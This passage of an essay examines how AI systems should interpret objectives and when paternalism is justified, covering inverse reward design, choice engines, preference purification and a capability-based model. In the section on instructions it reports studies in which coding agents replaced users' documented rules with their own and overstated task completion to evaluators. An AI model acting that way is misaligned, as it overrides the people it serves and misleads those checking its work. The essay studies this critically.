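Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a simulated robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot's path touched lava. One planner followed the proxy literally, and the others used worst-case planning with inverse reward design under either approximation.

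The task had four versions. In the simplest, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. This imitates the way points and winning diverged in CoastRunners.

The last two versions removed the lava indicator. For each cell, the robot received 50 numbers that varied randomly around an average that depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, she fitted a reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 samples of those three terrains. In the other, she first trained a classifier to sort cells into the three terrains, then attached rewards to its output.

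The paper shows the results as bar charts and gives no exact rates in its text. Inverse reward design with cautious planning touched lava less often than the literal planner in both versions with indicators. It did about as well with the raw numbers, although nobody had told the robot that lava existed. The classifier made the task much harder for every method because it had to label each lava cell as something familiar and had a good chance of labeling at least one as the target.

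These results show that the combination can work in a small world, but not how much the inference contributed, because no planner in the main comparison used the inferred probabilities to maximise expected reward. The outcome measure also favours caution, since a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. The researchers chose their planning method after comparing six variants on the two easier versions, and the best ones took the worst case separately at each step. If lava is bad under one candidate reward and ice is bad under another, such a planner penalises both on a route that crosses both, although no single candidate reward does.

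Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids unforeseen good things as well as bad ones, even a giant pot of gold. The method works only if the system can represent the true reward, and the rewards they used were all simple weighted sums. It requires solving a planning problem many times, which limits it to small environments. It also treats a designer's mistakes as random, whereas real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to better results, and *Active Inverse Reward Design (2018)* extends the method in that direction.

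A designer can also provide more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer (2018)* multiplies the likelihoods of these proxy rewards, so a reward written for a map with lava would finally change the probabilities of different true rewards for lava. The planner then maximises expected reward, which makes sense if the maps together cover every terrain.

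Hadfield-Menell reports that 30 people finished faster when they adjusted reward sliders for five maps one at a time than when they had to find a single setting for all five. The rewards they set one map at a time also led to better routes on 100 new maps, and they rated that process easier (5.49 against 2.35). A study of 60 people setting rewards for a robot arm had similar results. In both studies, participants tried to match a route shown on the screen, so the results measure how well people can express a goal they were given, not how well they know their own goals.

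### Applying the idea to instructions

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this reasoning beyond written rewards. It treats almost anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, each standing for some robot behaviour. A written reward stands for what the robot would do if it maximised that reward. The sentence "Do not go over the water" stands for the routes that avoid the water. Someone who switches the robot off has chosen to do so rather than do nothing. A system often has to guess which options the person was choosing from, and a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

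Researchers now apply the same idea to language-model agents, usually without the equations. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself. In the paper's example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and a user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. According to the logs, most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice.

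Their benchmark has 64 programming and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's files or by running it. The simulated user's first instruction covers at most two of them. Eight frontier models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks when the instructions stated all five requirements, but only 3% to 28% on the first attempt when they did not. Prompting the models to treat the instruction as evidence rather than the complete specification raised the share of requirements they met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points.

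Liu and colleagues sampled 100 failures across these models and four weaker ones. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and defended it through repeated attempts. In another 10, it acted on a mistaken belief of the user's that the records contradicted. An agent allowed to go beyond the letter of an instruction can therefore end up following its own standard instead of the user's. The benchmark can detect this because the project fixes the right answer in advance, and nobody wants to be charged twice. When the task is choosing someone's lunch, no right answer is fixed in advance.

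One response is to let agents interpret instructions but not judge their own success. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that agents on one benchmark claimed to have finished 29 to 38 percentage points more often than the official evaluator passed their work. They propose that an agent may plan, act and ask for its work to be marked complete, but that only evidence from an approved outside source can determine whether it is.

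Interpreting a stated objective also makes a system harder to predict. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, contrasted Emacs, a text editor that does exactly what he types, with Google's search engine, which tries to infer what he meant. He finds Emacs easier to reason about and would like powerful AI systems to be easy to reason about too. Hadfield-Menell replied that in complex settings "often predictable means predictably bad".

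### Whose intention the system serves

Inverse reward design departs from what an instruction literally says to serve its author's intention. This is hardly paternalism towards the author, because it corrects her means to an end she already has. Alice wants the robot to reach its target intact, so keeping it out of the lava is much like stopping Mill's man from crossing the unsafe bridge. If she does want it to cross lava, perhaps to test a heat shield, she can add lava to the training map, and her next reward will then count as evidence of whether she wants the robot to cross it.

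The stated objective is written by the designer, who may not be the person the system affects. In the equations, w stands for what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* still defines the true reward this way, as expressing "the designer's preferences over outcomes".

On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a company that makes household robots. The company fills a warehouse with mock homes and gives its roboticists a loose specification, and they adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in them. When the robot encounters something new in a family's living room, the method infers what the roboticists would have wanted, so the family's wishes count only to the extent that the roboticists cared about them.

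Suppose three companies each build a lunch assistant that earns one point for every salad it delivers, and each tests it only on people who have asked for help with a diet. The first company wants to help people keep to diets they have chosen. The second thinks people should eat healthily whether they want to or not. The third takes a commission from a salad chain. All three aims produce the same behaviour in testing, so no one can infer a company's aim from the written reward alone.

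If a diner who has given up her diet orders cake, an assistant that better inferred the first company's intention would get her the cake. One that better inferred the second company's intention would be a more competent paternalist, able to catch any loophole she found in the salad rule. One that understood the third company's intention would steer her to salad for the commission. Whether inverse reward design makes a system more paternalistic therefore depends on what the designer intended.

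In the interview, Hadfield-Menell warns of the same problem at a larger scale, a future in which Facebook gets good at aligning systems with itself while the public fails to align Facebook with the public. Outsiders might at least try to find out what objective a system is pursuing. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) audits a language model by inferring a distribution over its objectives from its behaviour. An auditor of the three lunch assistants would need to watch them in cases where the companies' aims lead to different choices, such as an order from someone who is no longer on a diet.

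A more direct remedy is to have the diner write the rule herself. Suppose that in January she told her assistant "no desserts on weekdays", with ordinary lunches in mind. She was not thinking of a colleague's birthday, so the rule is no evidence of what she wants on one. An assistant that interpreted the rule this way would have no reason to hold her to its wording at the party.

This is an advantage over literal obedience to old instructions, but it is harder to achieve for a diner than for a company. A company has its test maps on file, whereas the assistant has to guess what the diner was picturing in January, and she has no training environment to correct when it guesses wrong. The method also assumes that the author's true reward is the right thing to pursue. If she wrote the rule because of an eating disorder, an assistant that correctly understood what she meant could do her more harm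 than one that took her literally.

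## The case for acting on a person's good against their stated wishes

People can sincerely ask for things that harm them, so some writers think AI systems should aim at people's good and treat their choices as a fallible guide to it. The mildest of these proposals leaves the final choice with the person.

### Choice engines

Sunstein, who developed nudges with Thaler, has argued since 2024 for "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers choose between products. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) starts from internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves through lack of information or predictable errors. His examples in *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities* (2024) include cars and appliances. Suppose one car costs $3,000 less than another but burns $600 more fuel a year. A buyer who chooses it on price alone and keeps it for ten years spends an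 extra $6,000 on fuel, for a net loss of $3,000. A choice engine could show her the ten-year cost of each car and recommend the more efficient one, and she could still buy the other.

A printed label could show the same fuel figures, but a choice engine can adapt its advice to the buyer. If she drives so little that the less fuel-efficient car would cost her only $100 more a year, that car is the better buy for her. Sunstein wants extensive personalisation and free choice because consumers care about different things. Some households would pay to stop receiving reports about their energy use, so sending everybody the same advice leaves some people worse off.

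In *Brave new world?* (2025), Sunstein adds that the law might authorise or require choice engines, and that these engines might nudge or even require consumers to take account of costs to others. Limiting a buyer's options to protect her neighbours from exhaust fumes isn't paternalism, since the aim is not her own good. But an engine could rank cars by both costs to the buyer and costs to others, and a buyer who saw only the final ranking would not know how much of it was for her benefit.

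Sunstein holds that choice engines can both correct errors and preserve autonomy, and in *Liberal AI* (2026) he adds that they can respect people's dignity. This is most plausible when the engine only displays information. A buyer who is willing to pay $3,000 for the cheaper car's looks can ignore the fuel figure. But if the engine lists the efficient car first because people tend to pick the first option, it treats her as having overlooked fuel. If she has already taken fuel into account, the engine steers her toward the wrong car.

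Sunstein concedes that self-interested or badly informed people might control choice engines and exploit the biases the engines are supposed to correct. The engines might deceive or manipulate, so he wants legal safeguards. They might also have their own biases, including new ones that nobody can anticipate. These are large concessions, because the case for choice engines compares a flawed consumer with an adviser that may also be flawed.

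Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* describes a danger that would remain even if the system were honest and accurate. People can still choose any option, but the system is right so often that overriding it "starts to feel like pride", and they stop wanting to. This is a conjecture about how people would react, but it suggests that an override button is weak evidence of free choice unless people still press it when the system is wrong.

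### Standards for a person's good

A choice engine needs a standard for deciding which choices are mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein use a demanding form of informed preference, which is what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines economists' attempts to reconstruct such preferences from real choices, a practice it calls preference purification.

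One method discards choices people made when something impaired their reasoning, and trusts the rest if they are consistent. Another models the impairment and corrects for it. Suppose the diner scores cake 5 for taste and 1 for health, and salad 2 for taste and 5 for health. If she weights taste and health equally, salad wins 7 to 6. A tempting display doubles the weight she gives to taste, so cake wins 11 to 9. An economist who estimated both weights from her orders could set the weight on taste back to 1 and conclude that she really prefers salad. Some economists propose a similar correction for a doctor choosing treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor would use the patient's earlier answers about risky treatments to estimate how much the patient distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses, then correct for both.

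Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, went further in 2004 with a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. An assistant can correct the diner's hazelnut order by adding one fact to what she knows, but to extrapolate her volition it would also have to imagine her with the willpower she wishes she had and after years of reflection. The result might depend on whether the imagined diner read nutritionists or novelists first, and the real diner's present wishes do not settle which sequence is right. She also has no way to check the result, because it describes what someone who does not exist would want.

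People value things in many ways, including through choices, desires and pleasures, and a designer has to decide which of these an AI system should learn. Butlin's test, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, is whether a life that scored highly by the chosen values would be good for the person who holds them. One candidate is the human reward function, meaning a person's innate disposition to treat some things as valuable when learning what else to value. Using it would not require imagining a better version of anyone. Food, sex and some social contact are rewarding from the start, and injury and illness are negative, but people have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

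Butlin sees reason for optimism because what people learn to value depends on their circumstances, while the reward function they learn it from is more fundamental. A system that aimed at underlying rewards could help the diner who orders the cheapest soup because she grew up poor, since it would not treat that habit as settling what is good for her. A life high in reward would include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It may also include knowledge and achievement, since some researchers argue that progress in learning is itself rewarding, which would explain why people explore and play without being paid to.

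Butlin's reasons for pessimism are stronger. In standard reinforcement learning, the learner receives its reward from outside, but a human brain has to generate its own reward signal from what the person perceives. If the learner is a part of the brain that receives this signal, electrical stimulation could produce a life of very high reward, which few people would call good. If reward is pleasure, a pleasant simulation would score just as well. People also seem to learn values through several systems, which may have different reward functions, and the framework may describe human learning badly. In either case, an AI system would have no single function to learn. Even if there were one, serving it could conflict with a person's considered plans. Someone fasting for religious reasons, for example, gives up an innate reward on purpose.

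In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose human flourishing as a target for AI alignment. They compare the field with twentieth-century psychology, in which close study of illness was not enough to show what makes a life go well. An AI system can likewise avoid every harm on a list without doing anyone much good. In the research they draw on, flourishing covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. They argue that the ingredients of flourishing vary between people and cultures, and they warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise.

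They also warn that this project could turn into paternalism. They distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help bring their immediate actions into line with their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Users who just want a system that follows instructions could choose one.

Consent works best when it is specific. London and Heidari give the example of someone who installs software before a night out to stop himself sending messages while drunk. They consider this acceptable because he sets up the restriction himself to prevent behaviour he can foresee, and because it is limited in time and extent. A box marked "help me flourish" is much vaguer. If the diner ticks it in January and the assistant refuses her cake in June, it isn't obvious that her consent to guidance covers that refusal.

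### The subway case

London and Heidari also ask when someone may intervene without prior consent. They adapt an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman, in which a friend drags a distracted traveller off the wrong train. The traveller is upset until his friend explains the mistake. London and Heidari hold that paternalism is justified when it meets all four conditions in this table.

| Condition | How the subway case meets it |
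|---|---|
| Knowledge: the helper knows what the person would choose, given the person's own goals, if well informed | The friend knows that he wants to go uptown |
| Ignorance: the person is unaware of a fact that would change the choice | He has not noticed that this is the downtown train |
| No chance to inform: the helper cannot tell the person in time | The train is about to leave |
| Proportionality: the burden of intervening does not outweigh the risk of doing nothing | Being pulled off costs him less than a trip the wrong way |

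The friend would fail the last condition by injuring the traveller or stopping the whole train from leaving. The standard throughout is the traveller's own goals. Courts apply a similar standard, called substituted judgment, when someone must decide for a person who cannot. London and Heidari trace it in English law to at least 1860.

The hazelnut cake is the lunch order most like the subway case. If the diner's allergy is on file, the assistant can be fairly confident that she missed the hazelnuts and would not knowingly choose this cake. The other three explanations for her order fail the ignorance condition. The tired diner knows about her diet, the diner at a birthday knows why she wants cake, and the diner who has given up dieting knows she has. The assistant often cannot tell these cases apart, so it may fail the knowledge condition as well.

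Even the hazelnut case usually fails the third condition, because the assistant can message her. It may intervene only if she does not answer and the café is about to start on her order. Proportionality would then allow it to hold the order for a few minutes, but not to cancel her lunches for the rest of the week.

A chatbot is even less likely to meet the third condition. Suppose a user asks one to write a letter telling his bank to move his savings into a scheme that looks fraudulent. The chatbot may know almost nothing about his goals, but it can reasonably assume that he does not want to be robbed. He may well have missed the warning signs. But the chatbot can describe them before it writes the letter, because he reads its replies before acting on them. If it deliberately wrote a weak letter so that the bank would ignore it, the paternalism would be unjustified even if the scheme was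 a fraud.

There are exceptions. An AI agent with permission to pay a user's bills might find at midnight, just before a payment is due to go out, that the account details on the invoice have changed. If the user is asleep and the agent cannot wake her, holding the payment until morning meets all four conditions. London and Heidari's own example is a car that brakes when its driver is distracted. A user too drunk or distressed to take in a warning is a harder case, because a chatbot can judge his condition only from his words and could easily mistake bad spelling for drunkenness.

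London and Heidari expect justified paternalism to be rare and warn against reading their argument as a reason to design paternalistic AI systems. One reason they give is that helpers tend to be too sure of what other people value. The same overconfidence does more damage in a system with many users. Suppose an assistant takes a million lunch orders a day and overrides one in a hundred, each time because it is 95% sure the diner is mistaken. If it is right in only 80% of those cases, it wrongly overrides 2,000 orders a day.

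Under the four conditions, an assistant may never overrule the tired diner, because she knows what she is doing. Arneson rejects this kind of limit in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. He examines what he regards as the best arguments against overriding informed and voluntary choices, and concludes that there is no successful case against hard paternalism. If he is right, whether an assistant should overrule the diner depends on how much good it would do.

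### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Infante and colleagues doubt that the standard behind these corrections exists. They agree that people's choices depend on things that should not matter. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when delivery was at the same time of day. These choices are inconsistent, but that does not show which of them is mistaken.

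Preference purification assumes that one of a person's conflicting valuations is the real one. In the calculation with the tempting display, the economist treated a weight of 1 on taste as the diner's real valuation and a weight of 2 as a distortion. Infante and colleagues reply that psychology explains both weights in the same way, by what has caught her attention, so calling one of them correct adds nothing to the explanation. They conclude that economists are imagining an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors.

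They test this idea with a character called SuperReasoner, who has the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But no known procedure turns those facts into a single correct ranking, and if neither option is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever catches his eye. His choice might therefore depend on the display as much as Joe's does, even though he reasons perfectly.

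The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that evidence about Joe can settle the matter. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do. Infante and colleagues answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe's regrets also depend on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might regret having to eat fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. Asking Joe which of these is his true self may not help, since his answer could also depend on the setting.

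*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another reply, based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how they reason. A purified preference could then be one that fits with the rest of what Joe wants, without anyone having to imagine a perfect reasoner inside him. This answers the complaint about psychology, but Joe could make his attitudes fit together by giving up either cake or his diet.

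Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the objection has limits. They accept that a customer who buys identical energy from a more expensive supplier has probably made a mistake. The hazelnut order is similar, because a diner who weighs taste against health in any ordinary way would want to avoid an allergic reaction. The objection is much stronger against an assistant that overrules the tired diner because she gives taste too much weight today. It also weakens the case for simply obeying her, since an order that depends on the display is poor evidence of a settled preference for cake.

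### Interference with a person's judgement

Cholbi objects to paternalism even when the helper is right about what is good for someone. He thinks how wrong it is to substitute one's own judgement for another person's depends on which part of that person's agency the helper takes over. He distinguishes the powers to see an option as worth considering (recognition), to choose between options (discrimination), and to carry out a choice (satisfaction).

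Cholbi's example is a recovered alcoholic who does not want her adult child to drink. She could try to keep the child unaware of alcohol's appeal by avoiding restaurants that serve it, changing the channel during advertisements and interfering with the child's friendships. She could exaggerate the dangers of drinking. Or, if the child has already decided not to drink, she could conceal an invitation from a friend who drinks heavily. All of these involve deception, so Cholbi explains why some are more objectionable than others by the power each one interferes with. He considers hiding the invitation the least objectionable, because it serves a plan the child already has, and the censorship the worst, because it shapes what the child can want.

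An assistant could similarly leave cake off the menu it shows the diner, overstate the cake's sugar content, or, if she is still on her diet, hide a colleague's message offering her a slice. By Cholbi's ranking, leaving cake off the menu is the worst of these, although she might never notice. This matters for choice engines because every recommendation leaves something out. Leaving out sports cars because a buyer might be foolish enough to want one insults her judgement, unlike leaving out cars that don't fit in her garage.

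Cholbi accepts that offering someone reasons usually avoids paternalism, but adds that how they are offered matters. Someone who floods another person with reasons while pressing her for a quick decision doesn't give her room to think. A chatbot that repeated its warning in every reply would meet London and Heidari's demand to inform the user, but could still fail to respect him.

Automated paternalism may be no less serious than paternalism by people, even if a program cannot insult anyone. Fox (2019) argues in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism* that the insult is a lack of respect that people can show in many other ways, and that paternalism also matters because it intrudes on areas normally under a person's own control. An assistant that changes somebody's lunch order intrudes in this way whether or not it has any attitude towards her.

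Cholbi treats paternalism as presumptively wrong, so a large enough benefit can justify it. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* disputes Cholbi's ranking of kinds of paternalism. Suppose the child in Cholbi's example starts drinking and fifty years later has liver failure and depression. Following Derek Parfit, the paper suggests that the older person may be so different from the younger one that the younger one's drinking resembles harming someone else. Mill allowed interference to prevent harm to others, so the mother's censorship may not be wrong, even though it is the kind Cholbi ranks worst. The paper also imagines doctors giving a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion that he doesn't need to survive. They could hypnotise him so that he never thinks about transfusions, or so that he is paralysed and cannot escape. The paralysis interferes only with satisfaction, yet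 it seems at least as bad as stopping him from thinking about transfusions.

The argument about future selves would also support Sunstein, since it makes an internality look more like an injury to another person. The argument is stronger when the future self is more distant. The diner who feels sluggish this afternoon is the same person who ate the cake, while someone ruined by fifty years of drinking may have little in common with the student who began. Even that older person might not be grateful to the mother for deciding what the younger one was allowed to know.

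### Who may act on a person's good

Another objection concerns the reasons a helper acts on. *Paternalism and Exclusion* recounts an example from the philosopher Daniel Groll, in which a doctor treats a patient's wish not to have an operation as one consideration in deciding what would be good for the patient. The patient could reasonably be annoyed, because they meant their refusal to settle whether the operation went ahead.

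The same complaint can be made about reward learning. An assistant that treats an order as evidence of what is good for the diner does what Groll's doctor did, even if it concludes that she should have the cake. Groll infers that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, though *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) argues that he has misidentified the right. Designers could meet part of the complaint by letting the assistant use evidence to work out what she is asking for, but having it treat a clear request as decisive.

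In *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Parry objects to paternalism by arguing that people have a right to control how others use their good, similar to their right to control their body and property. If a neighbour borrows a woman's car without asking, he wrongs her even if he returns it with a full tank. Using a person's good here means justifying an action by pointing to how it benefits her. In a 2024 talk of the same name, Parry said it follows that once someone rejects a benefit, others may no longer appeal to it.

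If the diner tells the assistant to stop worrying about her health and order the cake, then on Parry's view her health can no longer justify sending salad, however large the benefit. Other reasons still apply, so the assistant could refuse to put the cake on a colleague's account. This right to refuse belongs to competent people, and a refusal may not count if the diner made it because she didn't know about the hazelnuts. LSE's summary of the 2026 paper describes the wrong as benefiting people "without adequately consulting our will", which would also cover an assistant that switched her lunch before she could object.

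*Paternalism and Exclusion* makes two replies to earlier versions of Parry's view. One is that reasons about a person do not belong to her the way her car does. This seems right, but it may not weaken Parry's view much. When a patient refuses surgery, her refusal makes it wrong for the surgeon to operate, and we can explain that without claiming that anyone owns the reasons for operating.

The other reply is harder to answer. In a case adapted from Arneson, Tom, a competent young man, is so upset by a disappointment, such as losing a job he wanted, that he intends to kill himself, although he knows he will probably change his mind. Stopping him seems justified. Parry could say that this wrongs Tom but is still right, as when somebody breaks a promise to a friend to help the victim of a road accident. But only the good it does Tom could make it right, and his refusal was supposed to rule out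 that justification.

Parry has suggested that a version of the view could keep the claim that using Tom's good trespasses on his rights but drop the claim that his good can never justify anything. That would allow his friends to stop him but would also require weighing the trespass against the benefit, much as Cholbi does. An assistant's maker could accept Parry's stricter rule for lunch, where little is at stake, but would still need a different one for emergencies.

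## Capability targets: what a person is able to do and be

An assistant that satisfies preferences tries to bring a diner the lunch she wants, and one that acts for her good tries to bring the lunch that is best for her. Both aim at what she ends up with, whereas the capability approach suggests aiming at what she is able to do and be, and leaving her to decide how to use that freedom. Amartya Sen pioneered the approach in the 1970s as a way to judge how well people's lives are going, and Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it.

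### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as travelling, being well nourished or having friends. A capability is a functioning that she has a real freedom to achieve, whether or not she chooses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates real freedom with voting. A woman with the right to vote still lacks the capability if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she cannot get there. She also lacks it if she lives close to a polling station but her society bars women from voting. A woman who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning.

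Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, so a measure that recorded only their functionings would treat them alike. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) uses this standard example to argue that a measure of quality of life has to include what people could have done instead.

Resources are a poor measure too, because people differ in what they can do with them. A bicycle greatly extends what someone can do in the Netherlands, which has many cycle paths, but not in a desert. Writers on capabilities attribute such differences to conversion factors, which include personal characteristics such as strength or literacy, social conditions such as norms about who may go where, and features of the environment such as climate.

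Sen's objection to measuring satisfaction starts with two people who have equal resources, one of whom uses a wheelchair. She has to spend part of her money on the chair and can still reach fewer places. A utilitarian might propose giving her more until the two are equally satisfied, but if she is cheerful and the other person is hard to please, the extra resources would go to the other person. Sen thought it was wrong to give people less help because they are easier to satisfy.

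### Why the approach seems to avoid the dilemma

The designer must either act on people's mistakes or have a licence to correct them. Supporters of the capability approach reply to both problems. They measure freedom instead of satisfaction, so being content with very little does not count as doing well. They also let each person choose her own functionings, the things she does and is, so they don't need a licence to overrule her. Crooked Timber's *[CA 02] The helicopter view* (2014) quotes Sen's definition, which evaluates a life by someone's "actual ability to do the different things a person has reason to value".

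An assistant with this target would show the diner the whole menu, point out the hazelnuts, check that neither the price nor a short lunch break is keeping her from the salad, and then order what she asks for. It would fall short of its target if the café sold only cake, even if cake was all she wanted that day. It would have no reason to refuse her a slice today, because eating it would not limit what she can eat tomorrow.

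### Adaptive preferences

Measuring freedom makes the most difference when people have come to want only what their circumstances allow. Philosophers call these wishes adaptive preferences. The diner who still orders the cheapest soup when her employer is paying may have such preferences.

An assistant that learns from her orders has no reason to keep offering her salmon once she has declined it often enough. An assistant with a capability target always has a reason to keep salmon available to her and to make sure she knows her employer will pay for it. If she still orders soup every day for the rest of her career, the assistant has not failed her.

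With a capability target, the designer also doesn't have to decide which adapted preferences are a problem. Suppose a runner injures her knee, takes up the piano and comes to care more about music than she ever did about running. She has adapted her preferences to her circumstances, probably wisely. A system that corrected adaptive preferences would have to tell her apart from the soup diner, although both sincerely prefer what they have. If the system instead keeps options open, it can treat them the same way.

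No system can keep every option open, so somebody has to choose which ones matter. The person's own wishes are a poor guide to that choice if the worry is that she has come to want less.

### A formal model of freedom and life plans

London and Heidari turned the capability approach into a mathematical model of how AI systems can help or wrong people. It starts with how a person turns resources into functionings. To read a library book, for example, she needs access to the book (a resource), the ability to see and to read (personal characteristics), and a library that she can get to and that will let her in (social conditions). If x stands for her resources, c for her characteristics, s for social conditions and f for the way she uses what she has, then

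b = f(x; s, c)

is a list of everything she would do and be. At any given moment she can choose x and f, but not c or s. Her freedom is the set of all the lists she could bring about:

Q = {b : b = f(x; s, c) for some x and f open to her}

Some of these ways of living are very bad. London and Heidari therefore define a smaller set, which they call her real freedom. A function r rates each way of living on a list of basic capabilities, and θ sets a minimum for each one:

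Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ on every basic capability}

The basic capabilities come from Nussbaum, whose list has ten entries: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, senses and imagination and thought, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. On this account, everyone is entitled to a Q* that contains at least one option. The argument for this entitlement does not depend on any particular view of the good life. People disagree about how to live, but they all have an interest in being able to form, pursue and change a life plan, and they need the basic capabilities to do so.

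The model represents the plan a person has formed by v, her separate scores for each of her goals, and keeps it apart from her everyday preferences, u. Her maximal set contains every way of living that no other beats, where beating means scoring no lower on any goal and higher on at least one:

M = {b in Q : no b′ in Q beats b}

A person's best plans by her own standards (M) come from Q rather than Q*, so they can include ways of living that fall below a basic minimum.

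London and Heidari state two conditions that any interaction with a person must meet to be morally permissible. An interaction here is anything that changes her resources, characteristics or social conditions.

- **Condition 1:** if Q* contained at least one option before the interaction, it must still contain at least one afterwards.
- **Condition 2:** for every b in M, she must still have some option b′ that v scores at least as high as b on every goal.

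Condition 1 is deliberately weak. It allows an interaction to shrink Q*, because people sometimes give up options for something they value more. An interaction can meet both conditions and still be wrong.

An interaction is weakly beneficial, the lower of two grades of benefit, if it improves Q by the standard of u. Every option she had before must have a counterpart afterwards that is at least as good, and some option afterwards must be better than one she had before. A voice-controlled speaker that saves her from fetching her phone to play music would usually qualify. Read literally, the formula also holds when nothing changes, as long as she already likes one of her options more than another, but the surrounding text makes clear that a real gain is intended.

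A meaningful benefit improves Q* by the standard of r, or M by the standard of v. London and Heidari reserve the word "assistance" for meaningful benefits. A rescue system that finds people under collapsed buildings improves real freedom. A language model that writes web pages for a small shop's owner who can't afford a developer advances her life plan if the shop is central to it. For someone who never wanted a web page, the same model might be only a weak benefit.

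These criteria all apply to the options a person has before she chooses, not to the one she picks. The model is therefore a way to judge how an assistant affects those options, and it leaves the choice among them to her.

### An older woman and her children

In one of London and Heidari's examples of unjustified paternalism, an adult child puts a monitoring system in an older parent's home because the child values safety over privacy, although the parent values privacy more. Suppose an older woman's two main goals are independence and family, and v scores the three ways of living open to her as follows.

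| Way of living | Independence | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 9 | 4 |
| Alone, with her children monitoring her | 6 | 5 |
| In a care home near her children | 2 | 6 |

All three options are safe enough to meet the threshold for bodily health, and no other basic capability is at stake, so Q and Q* are the same. M also contains all three, because each option that is better for family life is worse for independence.

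Now her children insist on monitoring her, so she can no longer live alone without it. This passes Condition 1, because she still has two safe ways to live, but fails Condition 2, because neither scores at least 9 for independence. Even if the monitoring became much more pleasant and scored (8, 10), removing the unmonitored option would still fail. A designer who added up the scores would approve the change, since the total would rise from 13 to 18. Condition 2 blocks it because the woman is the one entitled to decide how much independence to give up for more family life.

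Suppose the children instead buy her a fall detector that she can switch off, and she decides whom it calls. This gives her a new option at (9, 5), since her children worry less and their visits go better. Everything in M still has a counterpart at least as good, and (9, 5) is better than (9, 4), so the detector counts as assistance.

The detector also changes which options the model protects. Living alone without the detector has dropped out of M, which now contains only living alone with it and moving to the care home. If the children then made the detector compulsory, their decision would pass both conditions. London and Heidari could reply that she no longer controls a detector she may not switch off, so its independence score would fall below 9 and making it compulsory would fail Condition 2. This is a good reply in her case, but it depends on independence being one of her goals.

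The tired diner is less well protected, because the conditions on Q* and M protect a person's life plan but do little to protect her right to ignore it for an afternoon. If health is the only one of her goals that today's lunch affects, salad is the better choice, and an assistant that cancelled her cake would meet both conditions. The separate set of four conditions for justified paternalism rules this out, since the assistant could have reminded her of her diet and let her choose.

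### When living alone is no longer safe

Suppose the woman's balance gets worse, and living alone without any device now falls below the safety threshold. The same house no longer gives her the same functionings because her characteristics have changed. Q still contains the three original options if we leave the detector aside, but Q* now contains only monitored living and the care home. If she still scores the options as before, M has not changed.

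If her children now stop her from living alone, they still pass Condition 1 and fail Condition 2. Under the threshold, she is entitled to a safe way of living but doesn't have to choose it. London and Heidari argue that respect for people's autonomy limits how far society may force them to live above every minimum. For example, someone who finds her job fulfilling may work such long hours that she has little time for play, and nobody should make her work less.

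They are less permissive about extreme danger, and think society can reasonably prohibit activities such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear. If the ban is for the climbers' own good, they say, it must meet the conditions for justified paternalism. But one of those conditions is that the person is unaware of some important fact, and most people who climb without ropes know they could fall, so it is hard to see how a general ban could meet it. The same is true of the woman if she understands how bad her balance has become. If she doesn't, her children should tell her.

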